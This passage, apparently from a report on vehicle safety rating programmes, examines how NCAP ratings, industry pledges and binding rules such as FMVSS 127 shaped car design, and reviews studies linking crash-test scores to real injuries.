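Even a modest effect can pay for real changes to a car. Suppose a manufacturer earns a margin of m on each car, and the improvements needed for an award cost c per car and raise sales by a share g. The manufacturer comes out ahead if (m − c)(1 + g) is larger than m, or

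c < m × g / (1 + g)

If sales rise by 11 percent and the profit margin is a hypothetical $2,000 per car, a manufacturer can spend up to about $200 per car on the improvements without reducing its total profit. This estimate leaves out one-off engineering costs and assumes that rivals don't respond. If all the rivals win the award too, no manufacturer gains customers from it, but one that stops competing for it will lose some.

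Fleet buyers could strengthen the incentive considerably, because one fleet manager may choose hundreds of cars, but the evidence for this is much thinner. ASEAN NCAP (2023) lists getting fleet managers to use safer vehicles as one of Global NCAP's aims, but that doesn't show that fleet managers have done so. Insurers, who fund IIHS, have an interest in cars that injure fewer people, but that doesn't show that they charge less to insure a car with more stars, or that a manufacturer has ever changed a design because of their premiums.

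### Only the headline counts

American buyers can see a car's grade in every IIHS test, but Liu and colleagues found that buyers pay attention only to the award. The award therefore has the same weakness as a legal minimum, because manufacturers get no credit for improving a car that already qualifies. A company has a strong reason to improve a car that falls just short, but may not try if the car is far below the threshold.

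In theory, a finer score would reward every improvement. Liu and colleagues simulated a continuous rating and found that some cars with the award would lose up to half their sales, while some safer cars without it would gain as much. They estimate that driver deaths would fall by 5 to 7 percent. But the simulation holds car designs fixed, and manufacturers might invest less in safety without an award threshold to reach. Liu and colleagues think manufacturers would have to cut back a great deal to cancel out the benefit.

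By 2020, NHTSA's tougher star scale had become as crowded at the top as the one it replaced. Of the 353 cars the agency had rated from that model year, 73 percent had five stars and all the others had four, except one van. Gillis calls this "starflation". A manufacturer has little to gain from a fifth star when nearly three quarters of rated cars have one. IIHS avoids this problem by raising its requirements in most years.

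Manufacturers may do little to improve a result that is left out of the headline rating, as happened with pedestrian protection in Europe. Euro NCAP tested it from the start but published the results separately from the stars for protecting occupants. While manufacturers were competing for those stars, the European Commission called their response on pedestrian protection very poor. Only one car had earned four stars for protecting pedestrians, and fewer than 7 percent had earned three. The Commission expected progress only from new legislation.

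Buyers had less reason to care about pedestrian protection, since a softer bonnet protects somebody else. In 2009, Euro NCAP made a minimum pedestrian score a condition for a good overall rating, and the share of cars that protect pedestrians well rose noticeably. Euro NCAP also fixed some technical weaknesses in the test, and legal requirements were arriving at about the same time, so the rise can't be credited to the new condition alone. Still, a car could now lose a star because of a hard bonnet, which gave manufacturers a reason to protect pedestrians even if buyers didn't care about it.

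### The same name on a weaker car

Cars with the same name can differ by much more than the centre airbag missing from Australia's petrol Honda Civics. A manufacturer can sell one body design on several continents and, on some of them, leave out all the airbags or the frame reinforcements. Where the law doesn't require these parts and nobody publishes crash results, buyers can't see the difference, so adding them brings in no extra sales. In the formula above, g is then zero, and the manufacturer loses whatever it spends beyond the legal minimum. Cheap cars also have small margins, which leaves less to spend on safety even when buyers do respond.

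In 2014, India did not yet apply the UN's standards for frontal and side crashes. Global NCAP bought the basic versions of five popular small cars, none with airbags, and put them through the 64 km/h overlap test. The Maruti Suzuki Alto 800, Tata Nano, Hyundai i10, Ford Figo and Volkswagen Polo all got zero stars for protecting adults.

The five cars failed for different reasons. The structures of the Alto, the Nano and the i10 collapsed, so airbags alone would not have saved the driver. The Figo and the Polo kept their shape, and their main fault was the lack of airbags. Volkswagen withdrew the Polo without airbags from sale in India, and a version with two airbags got four stars. This fix was quick because the parts already existed for other countries. A car with a weak structure needs a redesign, which takes years and costs far more.

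In December 2018, the Tata Nexon became the first Indian car to get five stars from Global NCAP. It had received four stars a few months earlier, and Tata improved it and had it tested again. Tata evidently expected the extra star to help sell the car, since it paid for the changes and a second test.

India has had its own voluntary programme, Bharat NCAP, since October 2023. The transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in September 2026 that it had rated more than 30 models from 11 companies. He put the cost at about 6 million rupees per model, compared with 25 million under international programmes (Nakhwa, Murali and Chaturvedi, 2026, *Bharat NCAP 2 to Expand Safety Assessment From October 2027*). The lower cost makes it easier for manufacturers to volunteer. But as with NHTSA's pedestrian test, a company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part, and many buyers won't notice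 that a rating is missing.

The ministry published a draft revision in November 2025, MoRTH's *Bharat New Car Assessment Program* (2025), which is to replace the present rules in October 2027. It takes much of its text from Euro NCAP and other programmes, and it adds up weighted scores from five areas:

| Area | Share of the score | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 10% | Warnings, for example of drowsiness or a vehicle in the blind spot |
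| Accident avoidance | 10% | Stability control, braking for a car ahead |
| Crash protection | 55% | Five crash tests, child seats |
| Protection of vulnerable road users | 20% | Head and leg impacts, braking for pedestrians and motorcyclists |
| Post-crash safety | 5% | Rescue and extrication |

The five crash tests are a 64 km/h overlap impact, a full-width impact, a side barrier impact, a side pole impact and a rear impact. Autocar India's *Govt proposes Bharat NCAP 2.0 with wider crash tests and tougher ratings* reports that a car would need 70 points for five stars from 2027 and 80 from 2029, with a minimum score in each area.

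Two of the draft's rules address versions of a car with less safety equipment. The laboratory would crash-test the base variant, which has only the safety equipment that every version has. To get any stars, a car would need to have side curtain airbags and electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a skid, as standard equipment. Emergency braking would stay optional, but a car without it would lose 8 of the 100 points under accident avoidance and some more under vulnerable road users. Business Today's *Bharat NCAP 2.0* (2025) predicts that the rules will bring more standard equipment to entry-level cars, where India has lagged behind other countries.

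ASEAN NCAP, South-East Asia's programme, handled optional equipment differently. From 2013, when a car did well enough in the crash test for five stars but only some versions had stability control and seat-belt reminders, the programme gave those versions five stars and the rest four. Buyers could then see what the cheaper version lacked. The programme later combined its separate scores into one, partly because some manufacturers advertised only their best score.

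Latin NCAP also found weak cars when it started in 2010. Many models did badly in the frontal crash test, although their manufacturers regularly earned five stars in Europe. Some of these models had the same name as a car sold in Europe. The Chevrolet Onix, a bestseller in Latin America, later went from zero stars to five in less than a decade, but other new models in the region still get zero.

These are individual successes, and nobody has measured how much published tests alone have improved the average car in India or Latin America. David Ward of Global NCAP, in his foreword to ASEAN NCAP's plan, describes regulation as the push and consumer demand as the pull, and considers both necessary. He cites a count that only 40 of 193 UN member states apply at least seven of the eight priority UN vehicle safety standards.

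### The braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking became standard in the United States by another route. In 2016, NHTSA and IIHS brokered an agreement in which 20 manufacturers promised to fit it to at least 95 percent of their cars and light trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded by the production year that ended in August 2023. The promise was not legally binding, but the manufacturers reported their figures every year and the two organisations published them, so everyone could see which manufacturers were behind.

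All 20 met the target, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*:

| Production year ending in August | Manufacturers that reached 95 percent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, Volvo | 4 |
| 2020 | BMW, Hyundai, Mazda, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen | 10 |
| 2021 | Ford, Honda | 12 |
| 2022 | Mitsubishi, Nissan, Stellantis | 15 |
| 2023 | General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati, Porsche | 20 |

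Half the manufacturers finished three years early, so the deadline can't have been their motive, but competition for ratings may have been. IIHS required at least a basic system for its award starting with 2016 models, and an advanced one starting with 2017 models. But it typically based those braking ratings on optional packages, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a manufacturer could win the award and still charge extra for the system. The pledge closed that gap because compliance was measured by the cars a company actually built.

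For the slower half, the deadline probably mattered more. In 2020, five of the 20 automakers still fitted automatic emergency braking to fewer than half of their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*. Stellantis went from 43 percent in 2021 to over 95 percent a year later, and Automotive Fleet's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light duty vehicles* describes similar increases at four of the five companies that finished last.

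The pledge was also fairly easy to keep. It covered only low-speed systems, as NHTSA noted in 2020, so a car could count towards the 95 percent and still fail to stop at higher speeds. It also left out heavier vehicles. Among those between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, only Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had reached the goal when the pledge ended, according to The BRAKE Report's *Automakers Achieve AEB Milestone, Paving Way for Safer Roads*.

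### Other reasons to build safer cars

Manufacturers also improve cars because they expect the law to become stricter, but the timing is evidence against this being the main reason they fulfilled the pledge. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Automatic emergency braking reaches benchmark* (2024) reports that NHTSA proposed a binding rule on 31 May 2023. By then, 15 manufacturers had already done what they pledged. They may still have signed in 2016 hoping to avoid or delay such a rule, and the completion figures can't rule that out.

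Europe's new legal crash tests took effect at almost the same time as Euro NCAP began, so manufacturers would have had to strengthen many of their cars anyway. India likewise began to require frontal and side crash tests for new models in October 2017, shortly after the Nexon went on sale. New laws can explain why the worst cars disappeared, but they are a much weaker explanation for why Renault fitted curtain airbags or why Tata wanted a fifth star, since the law required neither.

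Liability is another reason, above all in the United States, where an injured driver can sue a manufacturer over a weak design even if the car met every federal standard. But American and Japanese companies faced the same American courts around 1980 and, if Gillis is right, reacted to the crash tests in opposite ways. Lawsuits are also much less of a threat in Europe and India. The effects of liability and published ratings are hard to separate completely, because a published crash result can help a plaintiff show that a manufacturer knew about a weakness.

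Airbags, cameras and radar sensors have also become cheaper, which would have put them into more cars even without ratings. Ratings may have contributed to the lower prices, since parts get cheaper when manufacturers order them by the million. But if falling costs and general progress were the whole explanation, cars should have improved gradually, with no particular change when a new test began.

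IIHS issued its first frontal ratings in 1995. Among models designed before that year, newer designs did no better in the test than older ones. Among models redesigned in 1995 or later, results improved steadily with each design year. Manufacturers also redesigned an unusually large number of models in 1995, probably because they knew the test was coming. Falling costs don't explain why the improvement began so suddenly.

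## How ratings and binding rules change each other

Ratings often reward a safety feature before laws require it. A programme starts giving credit for the feature when few cars have it. Manufacturers fit it to earn the credit, the parts get cheaper, and after some years most new cars have it. Legislators can then require it without barring many models from sale, and the law also binds manufacturers that ignored the rating. By then almost every car would earn the credit, so the programme drops the test or replaces it with a harder one.

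NHTSA has figures for the early part of this cycle. When it began giving a checkmark for forward collision warning in 2011, about 6 percent of vehicles had a system that met its criteria, and by 2023, 92 percent did. NHTSA also reports that automatic braking behind another vehicle rose from under 5 percent in 2017 to over 80 percent of 2023 models. The agency credits its checkmarks, but IIHS's awards and the manufacturers' braking pledge also encouraged adoption during those years, so nobody can say how much of the rise the checkmarks caused.

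### One full turn in Europe

Euro NCAP's full-width frontal crash test went from consumer rating to legal requirement to replacement in eleven years. Euro NCAP introduced the test in 2015, at 50 km/h. The EU's General Safety Regulation (Regulation 2019/2144) then made a full-width crash test at that speed a condition of type approval, for new types of car from July 2022 and for all new cars from July 2024. In 2026 Euro NCAP replaced its own test with a milder one at 35 km/h, to improve protection for small and older people.

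The new crash, at 35 km/h instead of 50, involves about half the energy ((35 / 50)² = 0.49). Euro NCAP could drop the severe version because the law now covers it. But a manufacturer that beats the legal test by a wide margin now gets credit only through the few sled tests and simulations that Euro NCAP scores at 50 and 56 km/h. A country whose law includes no full-width crash would lose more by copying the 2026 protocol, since nobody there would run the severe version.

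The same regulation covers driver assistance. It has required automatic emergency braking (AEB), intelligent speed assistance and emergency lane keeping, which steers a car back when it is about to leave its lane, on new types of car since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024. For braking for pedestrians and cyclists, both dates are two years later.

These legal requirements are modest. Under the UN regulation that sets the braking test, automatic emergency braking (AEB) must work when a car approaches another car at 10 to 60 km/h, and near the top of that range it only has to slow the car before impact. Euro NCAP tests the same situation at up to 80 km/h and also runs tests at junctions and with motorcyclists. For speed assistance, the law lets drivers override the system or switch it off, while Euro NCAP checks on public roads whether it reads signs correctly. Manufacturers in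 Europe can therefore still gain from building a better system than the law requires.

### The American braking standard

American regulators set the legal requirement much higher than the braking pledge. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to write a minimum standard for crash avoidance, and in May 2024 the agency issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The standard applies from September 2029 to new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds, and small manufacturers get an extra year. A system could count towards the pledge by cutting the car's speed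 by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, according to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB*.

The US braking standard is about as strict as NHTSA's new rating tests. Both allow no contact at up to 100 km/h and include pedestrians in the dark. A car that fails the rating tests would probably fail the legal ones too, and its manufacturer could no longer sell it once the standard applies. NHTSA's checkmark can therefore reward better braking only in the few years before the legal deadline. In Europe, a car can meet the law and still score badly for braking.

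Manufacturers petitioned against the standard within weeks. NHTSA responded in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarifying the rules for warning signals, correcting an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian and denying the other requests. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main manufacturers' association, challenged the standard in court, calling it practically impossible to meet with available technology. A month later the government asked the court to suspend the case while it reviewed the rule, and the court has not yet decided the case.

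The manufacturers' main worry is needless braking. To stop in time from 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 8.8 m/s² must start about 1.6 seconds before it would hit the obstacle, when it is still 44 metres away and its driver may be about to change lanes. John Bozzella, who heads the association, predicts erratic cars and frustrated drivers, and warns that some models could disappear from the market. The risk is smaller than the top speed suggests, because in the standard's tests above 80 km/h the driver is already braking, but not hard enough, and the system only adds force.

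NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at a yearly cost of $354 million, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. That is roughly $1 million per life saved, without counting the injuries prevented.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for mandatory automatic emergency braking to September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The original dates stand until the agency completes the change (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*). The evidence for the delay comes from the rating programme's preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which braking systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA fears that manufacturers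 would be unable to certify some cars and so could not sell them, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line.

Safety advocates call the proposed extension unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). IIHS thought even the original lead time was too long, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Welcomes New AEB Rule But Disappointed in Delayed Implementation Timeline* (2024).

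The test results are weak evidence of how cars built in 2029 will perform. Manufacturers had largely designed their 2025 models before NHTSA issued the standard, and they have several more years to improve their cars. Basic automatic braking spread from under 5 percent of vehicles to over 80 percent in about six years. But a law requires every car to pass, and bringing the slowest fifth up to the standard may take as long as the rest did.

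In May 2026 the Tesla Model Y became the first car to pass NHTSA's new driver-assistance tests, according to TimesLIVE's *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026). At least one car on sale can therefore brake for pedestrians as reliably as the rating requires. The result doesn't settle the dispute, because the manufacturers call braking for a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h unrealistic, and that isn't among the four systems TimesLIVE lists.

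### When the stars bunch up

GAO warned in 2005 that American scores had risen so high that they differed little between models. NHTSA's tougher scale spread the ratings out for a while after it took effect with 2011 models, but by 2020 nearly every rated car had four or five stars again.

One way to measure how much information buyers lose is to pick two cars at random and ask how likely they are to have different ratings. With 73 percent at five stars and 27 percent at four, as in 2020, the chance is

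2 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.39

NHTSA had intended about 15 percent of cars to get five stars and half to get three or fewer, which leaves 35 percent for four. With that distribution, two random cars would have had different star ratings at least 60 percent of the time. By 2023, 92 percent of vehicles could earn the checkmark for forward collision warning, so it distinguishes between two random cars only 15 percent of the time.

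A programme can fix this by moving the thresholds or adding tests. NHTSA proposed to do both in December 2015. It planned new dummies, a pedestrian protection test, and credit for blind-spot detection, better headlights, amber rear turn signals and automatic braking both for pedestrians and when reversing. Cars would have received separate ratings for crash protection, crash avoidance and pedestrian protection, plus a new overall rating.

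The agency never carried out this plan as a whole. In the same month, Congress passed the FAST Act, which called for crash-avoidance information on the window label. In March 2022 NHTSA was still collecting comments on how to provide it and had made no formal proposal. In 2021 Congress had also given the agency a year to finish the work it began in 2015. As a result, NHTSA adopted the pedestrian test, four more driver-assistance systems and a ten-year roadmap for later changes in late 2024. The roadmap included parts of the 2015 plan, though NHTSA did not consider its decision an extension of that plan. NHTSA proposed rear automatic braking separately in May 2026. The manufacturers' association then asked for more time to comment, and NHTSA gave it another 30 days.

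### A year's delay at the manufacturers' request

The 2024 changes were due to start with the 2026 model year, which began in September 2025. In April 2025 the manufacturers' association asked for a delay of at least one year. Its best argument was that NHTSA had not yet published the procedures for the pedestrian test, so manufacturers could not be sure whether their cars would pass. A manufacturer that tested early might have to pay to repeat the tests once the procedures were final.

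The association also complained about the lead time, which gave manufacturers less than a year to redesign cars, buy equipment, upgrade laboratories and reschedule testing. Few models would have qualified at first, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. The association also said technical questions remained open and objected to pass-or-fail results.

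NHTSA granted the one-year postponement in September 2025 and published the pedestrian test procedures at the same time. It accepted that its own lateness had caused much of the uncertainty. It also wanted time to try out the tests on 2025 models, correct any errors in the procedures and build two databases for the results. It agreed that graded results would be useful to buyers but refused to delay the programme while it finished researching how to present them.

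A postponement usually penalises the companies that prepared on time. NHTSA partly avoided this by giving checkmarks to 2026 models that already met the new driver-assistance requirements. Manufacturers could carry the checkmarks over to 2027 if the system's hardware and software stayed the same. NHTSA gave no early credit for pedestrian protection, because companies had not known enough about the final test to be sure of meeting it.

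### Later dates and two retired tests

In August 2026, NHTSA proposed to move more of its plans back. PolicyRisk lists the main changes to the roadmap, which would now cover 2026 to 2035:

| Planned change | New timing |
|---|---|
| Crash-avoidance rating | One year later than planned |
| Revised crash, pedestrian and overall ratings, with a new window label | Two years later than planned |
| Updated rating of how easy child seats are to use | Late 2028 (newly added) |
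| Intelligent speed assistance | 2035, after research that ends by 2031 |
| Monitoring for drowsy drivers | 2036 models |

Speed assistance would enter the American rating 13 years after European law began to require it. The American safety agency has proposed delaying at least 18 tests of safety technology and has missed the deadlines for at least 10 rules that Congress ordered, according to Sada El-Balad's *اتهامات خطيرة لوكالة السلامة الأمريكية بالتقاعس عن إنقاذ الأرواح*, an Egyptian report based on the American trade paper Automotive News. Critics quoted in the report expect the delays to cause avoidable deaths.

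NHTSA also proposed to retire two old tests. One is the fishhook, a rollover rating test in which a car turns sharply one way and then the other. Congress had demanded a moving rollover test for consumers in 2000, as NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program; Rollover Resistance* (2003) explains. From 2027 models onwards, the agency would rely instead on a swerving test in the federal standard for electronic stability control, which has been compulsory on all new light vehicles since 2011. Euro NCAP similarly let a legal test take over from its full-width crash test. NHTSA's rating would still include the calculation of how top-heavy a car is, but the legal swerve mainly shows whether a car skids out of control, so buyers would no longer learn whether its wheels lift.

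The other test uses a dummy to check whether an inflating side airbag could injure someone sitting too close to it. Manufacturers have to submit results for up to 30 positions per vehicle. NHTSA believes that both tests have achieved their original goals, according to *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Removal of Dynamic Rollover Resistance Test*, a summary by the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. PolicyRisk adds two other reasons for dropping the airbag test. Laboratories find its results hard to reproduce, and nobody has shown that they correlate with injuries in real crashes. Those are good reasons to drop it, but they also make it hard to know whether the test ever achieved its goal.

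### Why Europe revises faster

Euro NCAP now works on a three-year cycle and has already announced changes for 2029. Before the 2024 decisions, NHTSA's last major upgrade took effect with 2011 models.

Government ownership is one possible explanation, which officials in Europe and Australia gave to GAO. But India's government-run programme had a draft revision only two years after its launch, so a government can evidently move quickly. IIHS, which is private and works in the same market as NHTSA, replaced its original braking test in 2024 with one run at higher speeds that includes motorcycles and lorry trailers. American manufacturers can therefore cope with frequent changes too.

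NHTSA's public comment procedure slows the agency down, but it can't alone account for the nine years between the 2015 proposal and the 2024 decisions. NHTSA completed that procedure for its previous upgrade in about 18 months, between early 2007 and the summer of 2008.

Money and staff probably matter more. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* reports that NHTSA's staff has shrunk by 30 percent from its 2024 peak and its funding by 7 percent. But the backlog is older than these cuts. By 2022, the agency had issued six of the 22 binding rules that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, all six late. The article also defends some delays. NHTSA proposed compulsory automatic braking for heavy lorries while it was still investigating reports of such systems braking for no reason, and truckers welcomed the pause. This argument supports postponing a binding rule more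 than postponing a rating, since nobody has to fit a system just because a rating programme tests it.

The timing of the longest gap is consistent with a political cause. NHTSA had no Senate-confirmed head from January 2017 to May 2022, which covers most of the years when the 2015 proposal was unfinished. A new president can also reopen a previous administration's decisions, as happened with the 2025 review of the braking standard. No government behind Euro NCAP can reopen its decisions alone.

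Slow revision doesn't give manufacturers more time to prepare. Companies selling in Europe learned years in advance about some of the changes due in 2029, while those selling in the United States waited nine years for a decision and then had less than a year to comply. NHTSA's roadmap could give them similar notice if its dates held, but the agency proposed changing those dates less than two years after publishing the roadmap.

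## Whether better-rated cars protect people on the road

A manufacturer can learn to do well in a crash test without making its cars much safer in ordinary crashes, so researchers have compared test results with accident records. They have also asked whether the programmes themselves made cars safer. That is harder to establish, because a score could predict injuries very well even if no manufacturer had changed a car in response to it.

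Simple death rates are a poor guide to whether better-rated cars protect people. Fast cars popular with young men have very high death rates because of how their owners drive, even when the cars are well built. A 1983 comparison of early American crash results found 207 driver deaths a year per million registered cars among models that met the head-injury limit at 35 mph, and 217 among those that exceeded it. Within these groups, the rates ranged from 73 to 459, so differences between drivers could easily have hidden a difference in how well the cars protected them.

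### Two cars in one crash

In a 1992 law, Congress told NHTSA to find out whether its test scores predicted real injuries. Kahane (1994) studied this question using 396 head-on collisions between two passenger cars from model years 1979 to 1991. In each collision, both drivers wore belts, at least one of them died, and NHTSA had crash-tested both models or closely related ones.

Two cars that collide head-on share the same road, weather and impact. Once they hit, how carefully each driver was driving hardly matters. Who survives depends mainly on how well each car protects its driver, how much each car weighs, and how easily each driver is injured.

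Kahane adjusted for weight, age and sex by calculating how many deaths to expect in each group of cars if all the cars protected their drivers equally well. When 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars collide with 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars, his formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women from these differences alone.

In 125 of the collisions, one car's dummy had recorded a chest acceleration above 56 g in NHTSA's test and the other's had not. In the cars with the worse score, 80 drivers died, although Kahane expected 68.2. In the others, 74 died and he expected 77.6. The better cars therefore had a risk of death that was lower by

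1 − (74 / 80) / (77.6 / 68.2) ≈ 0.19

or 19 percent. Dividing the cars by head readings gave 14 percent, and dividing them by the force on the thighs gave 20 percent. The thigh result is odd, because leg injuries alone rarely kill anyone. Kahane noted that well-designed cars tend to do well on all the readings, so a low thigh force may simply be a sign of a good car.

A good combined score for all three body regions gave an advantage of 26 percent, but Kahane had chosen the weights to fit these same crashes, which somewhat inflates the figure. He put the overall advantage of a good score at 20 to 25 percent. Few of the collisions resembled NHTSA's full-width test, so the scores are evidently informative about other frontal crashes too.

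Kahane also compared older and newer cars, using 1,189 head-on collisions in which at least one car matched a tested model:

| Model years | 1979–82 | 1983–86 | 1987–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' risk of death (average = 100) | 119 | 95 | 91 |
| Average Head Injury Criterion in the test | 1,052 | 915 | 827 |
| Cars with a poor combined score | 49% | 14% | 9% |

Most of the improvement came within a few years of the first tests, which is consistent with manufacturers responding to them. But Kahane did not claim to know how much of the improvement the programme had caused.

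### Stars in Swedish crashes

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, used the same idea with Swedish police reports from 1994 to early 2000. For each group of cars, they divided the number of injured drivers in those cars by the number of injured drivers in the cars they collided with. In crashes involving four-star cars, 20 had a seriously or fatally injured driver on both sides, 11 only in the four-star car and 28 only in the other car:

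(20 + 11) / (20 + 28) ≈ 0.65

A value below 1 means that the drivers of these cars came off better than their opponents. Heavier cars have an advantage here, so Lie and Tingvall also adjusted the values by 7 percent for every 100 kg of difference in weight:

| Euro NCAP rating | Crashes | Relative risk of serious or fatal injury | With weight differences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1994 models or newer) | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
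| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall described cars with three or four stars as about 30 percent safer than the rest. Part of this advantage came from weight, since the three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than the two-star cars. The advantage is 16 to 29 percent by the figures in the last column, depending on which groups are compared. The four-star figure is based on only 59 crashes.

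For all injuries together, most of them minor, injury risk did not clearly differ by star rating. This gap matters because police often record a neck injury as minor even when it causes pain for years. Lie and Tingvall also warned against treating their result as proof that the stars predict injuries, especially for a single model. Manufacturers that care about safety tend to do well in the tests anyway, and a car designed purely for the tests might do worse on the road than its stars suggest.

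Later Swedish studies have mostly strengthened the evidence that better-rated cars protect people. One compared two-star and five-star cars using police and insurance records, and found consistently lower injury risks in the five-star cars. Another, which included more than 200,000 two-car crashes, found that star ratings were consistent with injury outcomes at every level of severity it examined.

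### Offset and side crashes in America

IIHS has checked most of its crash tests against deaths on American roads. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) summarises the results. In 2005, Farmer looked at crashes between vehicles of the same type, one rated good in the 40 percent overlap frontal test and the other poor. In head-on collisions, the driver of the vehicle rated good had 74 percent lower odds of dying, with a margin of error from 28 to 91 percent. When he included all crashes between such pairs, even non-frontal ones, for which a frontal rating is less informative, the advantage shrank to 34 percent and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

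The side ratings have a stronger record. Teoh and Lund found in 2011 that drivers of vehicles rated good were 70 percent less likely to die in a side crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor, and drivers of vehicles rated marginal were 49 percent less likely. For the small overlap test, Teoh and Monfort found in 2023 that drivers of vehicles rated good were only 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. IIHS introduced this test after studying deaths in cars that did well in the older overlap test, so many of the cars rated poor were probably already fairly strong.

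All of these studies come from the institute that issues the ratings, just as Kahane worked for the agency that issues the star ratings. The Swedish results are a useful check on them, although Lie worked for the Swedish road administration and Sweden's government helped found Euro NCAP.

### Pedestrians and automatic braking

Pedestrian scores are harder to validate because a crash with a pedestrian involves no second car for comparison. In *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues compared the scores with the injuries of pedestrians hit by cars in Sweden. The risk of lasting harm was lower with medium-scoring cars than with low-scoring ones, by 17 percent for injuries causing at least 1 percent medical impairment, 26 percent for at least 5 percent, and 38 percent for at least 10 percent.

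The researchers found these reductions only on roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h and no significant benefit at higher limits, which is consistent with a test that simulates an impact at 40 km/h. They had too few cases to study high-scoring cars. German police records from 2009 to 2011 show a similar pattern, with 0.37 percent of injured pedestrians dying when the car had 22 points, compared with 0.58 percent when it had 5.

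The largest data set on automatic emergency braking comes from PARTS, a partnership in which manufacturers and NHTSA share data. The Safety Record's *Why NHTSA Matters*, an article by American safety advocates, reports the partnership's latest figures. Nine manufacturers contributed information on 98 million vehicles, which PARTS matched with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. Vehicles with automatic braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49 percent less often. The reduction grew from 46 percent in 2015–2017 models to 52 percent in 2021–2023 models. Vehicles with pedestrian braking had only 9 percent fewer frontal crashes into pedestrians and other people outside vehicles.

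These figures compare vehicles that have a system with vehicles that don't. They don't show whether a car that avoids the target in every test run has fewer crashes than one that hits it in some of them. The evidence for braking scores is therefore weaker than the evidence for crash-test ratings, although a system can be worth having even if buyers can learn little from the score about which version is best.

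### Weight, sex and the single model

Tests against a fixed barrier don't account for the other car's weight, and Pastor's *Paired-Comparison Study* measured how much this matters in Germany. Pastor started with 495 frontal collisions between cars that Euro NCAP had tested, in each of which at least one person was seriously or fatally injured. The car whose driver had the milder injury counted as the winner. Removing ties and crashes between cars with equal stars left 220 collisions usable for evaluating the ratings.

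The statistical model gives each star level a strength, starting at 0 for one star and rising to 0.900 for four. If two such cars weigh the same and have drivers of the same sex, the probability that the four-star driver comes off better is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.900)) ≈ 0.71

But weight was the most influential factor in the model. By Pastor's estimate, a one-star car of 2,000 kg and a four-star car of 1,500 kg are evenly matched. If they collide head-on at a combined 100 km/h and stay together after impact, the lighter car changes speed by about 57 km/h and the heavier one by about 43, so the driver of the four-star car is in a more violent crash.

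In a collision between equally rated cars of the same weight, a woman had only a 36 percent chance of faring better than a man. In the model, this disadvantage cancels about two thirds of the difference between one star and four. A woman in a four-star car would still fare better than a man in a one-star car of the same weight, but only in 58 percent of collisions. The tests behind these ratings used dummies the size of an average man. Pastor couldn't adjust for age with the available data, though Kahane's formulas show how much age can matter.

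Results for a single model are less reliable than those for a large group of models. In the early 1980s, NHTSA crashed 14 consecutively built Chevrolet Citations at three laboratories. The driver's head readings still had a standard deviation of 26 percent of the average, partly because of differences between the laboratories. Such errors largely cancel out over hundreds of models, but a buyer chooses one car, and most programmes crash that model only once in each type of test.

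### The case against the American frontal test

David Viano, a former General Motors scientist who edits the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, once supported the 35 mph test. In 2024 he concluded that the test had produced its safety benefits by about 2000 and that manufacturers had since only been tuning belts and airbags to earn stars.

He compared 31 NHTSA crash tests of small and midsize cars. Ten were from around 1980, before manufacturers designed for the test, and the rest came from five manufacturers at roughly ten-year intervals. The crash pushed the wall between engine and cabin back by an average of 235 mm around 1980 and 17 mm around 2020. The driver's head readings fell by 40 percent in the first decade and were 76 percent below the starting point by 2020, but with so few cars, the later decline was not statistically significant. Chest acceleration fell by 18 percent in the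 first decade and hardly changed after that.

Viano then examined the government's detailed records of American crashes. In the test, a car's speed changes by about 39 mph, including the rebound. Among belted occupants in frontal crashes, only 0.33 percent experienced a change of 35 to 40 mph, and they accounted for 8.6 percent of the severe injuries. Almost half of the severe injuries occurred in crashes with a change below 25 mph. He argued that a stiff front end and a firm belt help in a violent crash but can put more force on the occupant in a mild one. Mild crashes are so common that a small increase in their risk could cancel a large improvement at high speed.

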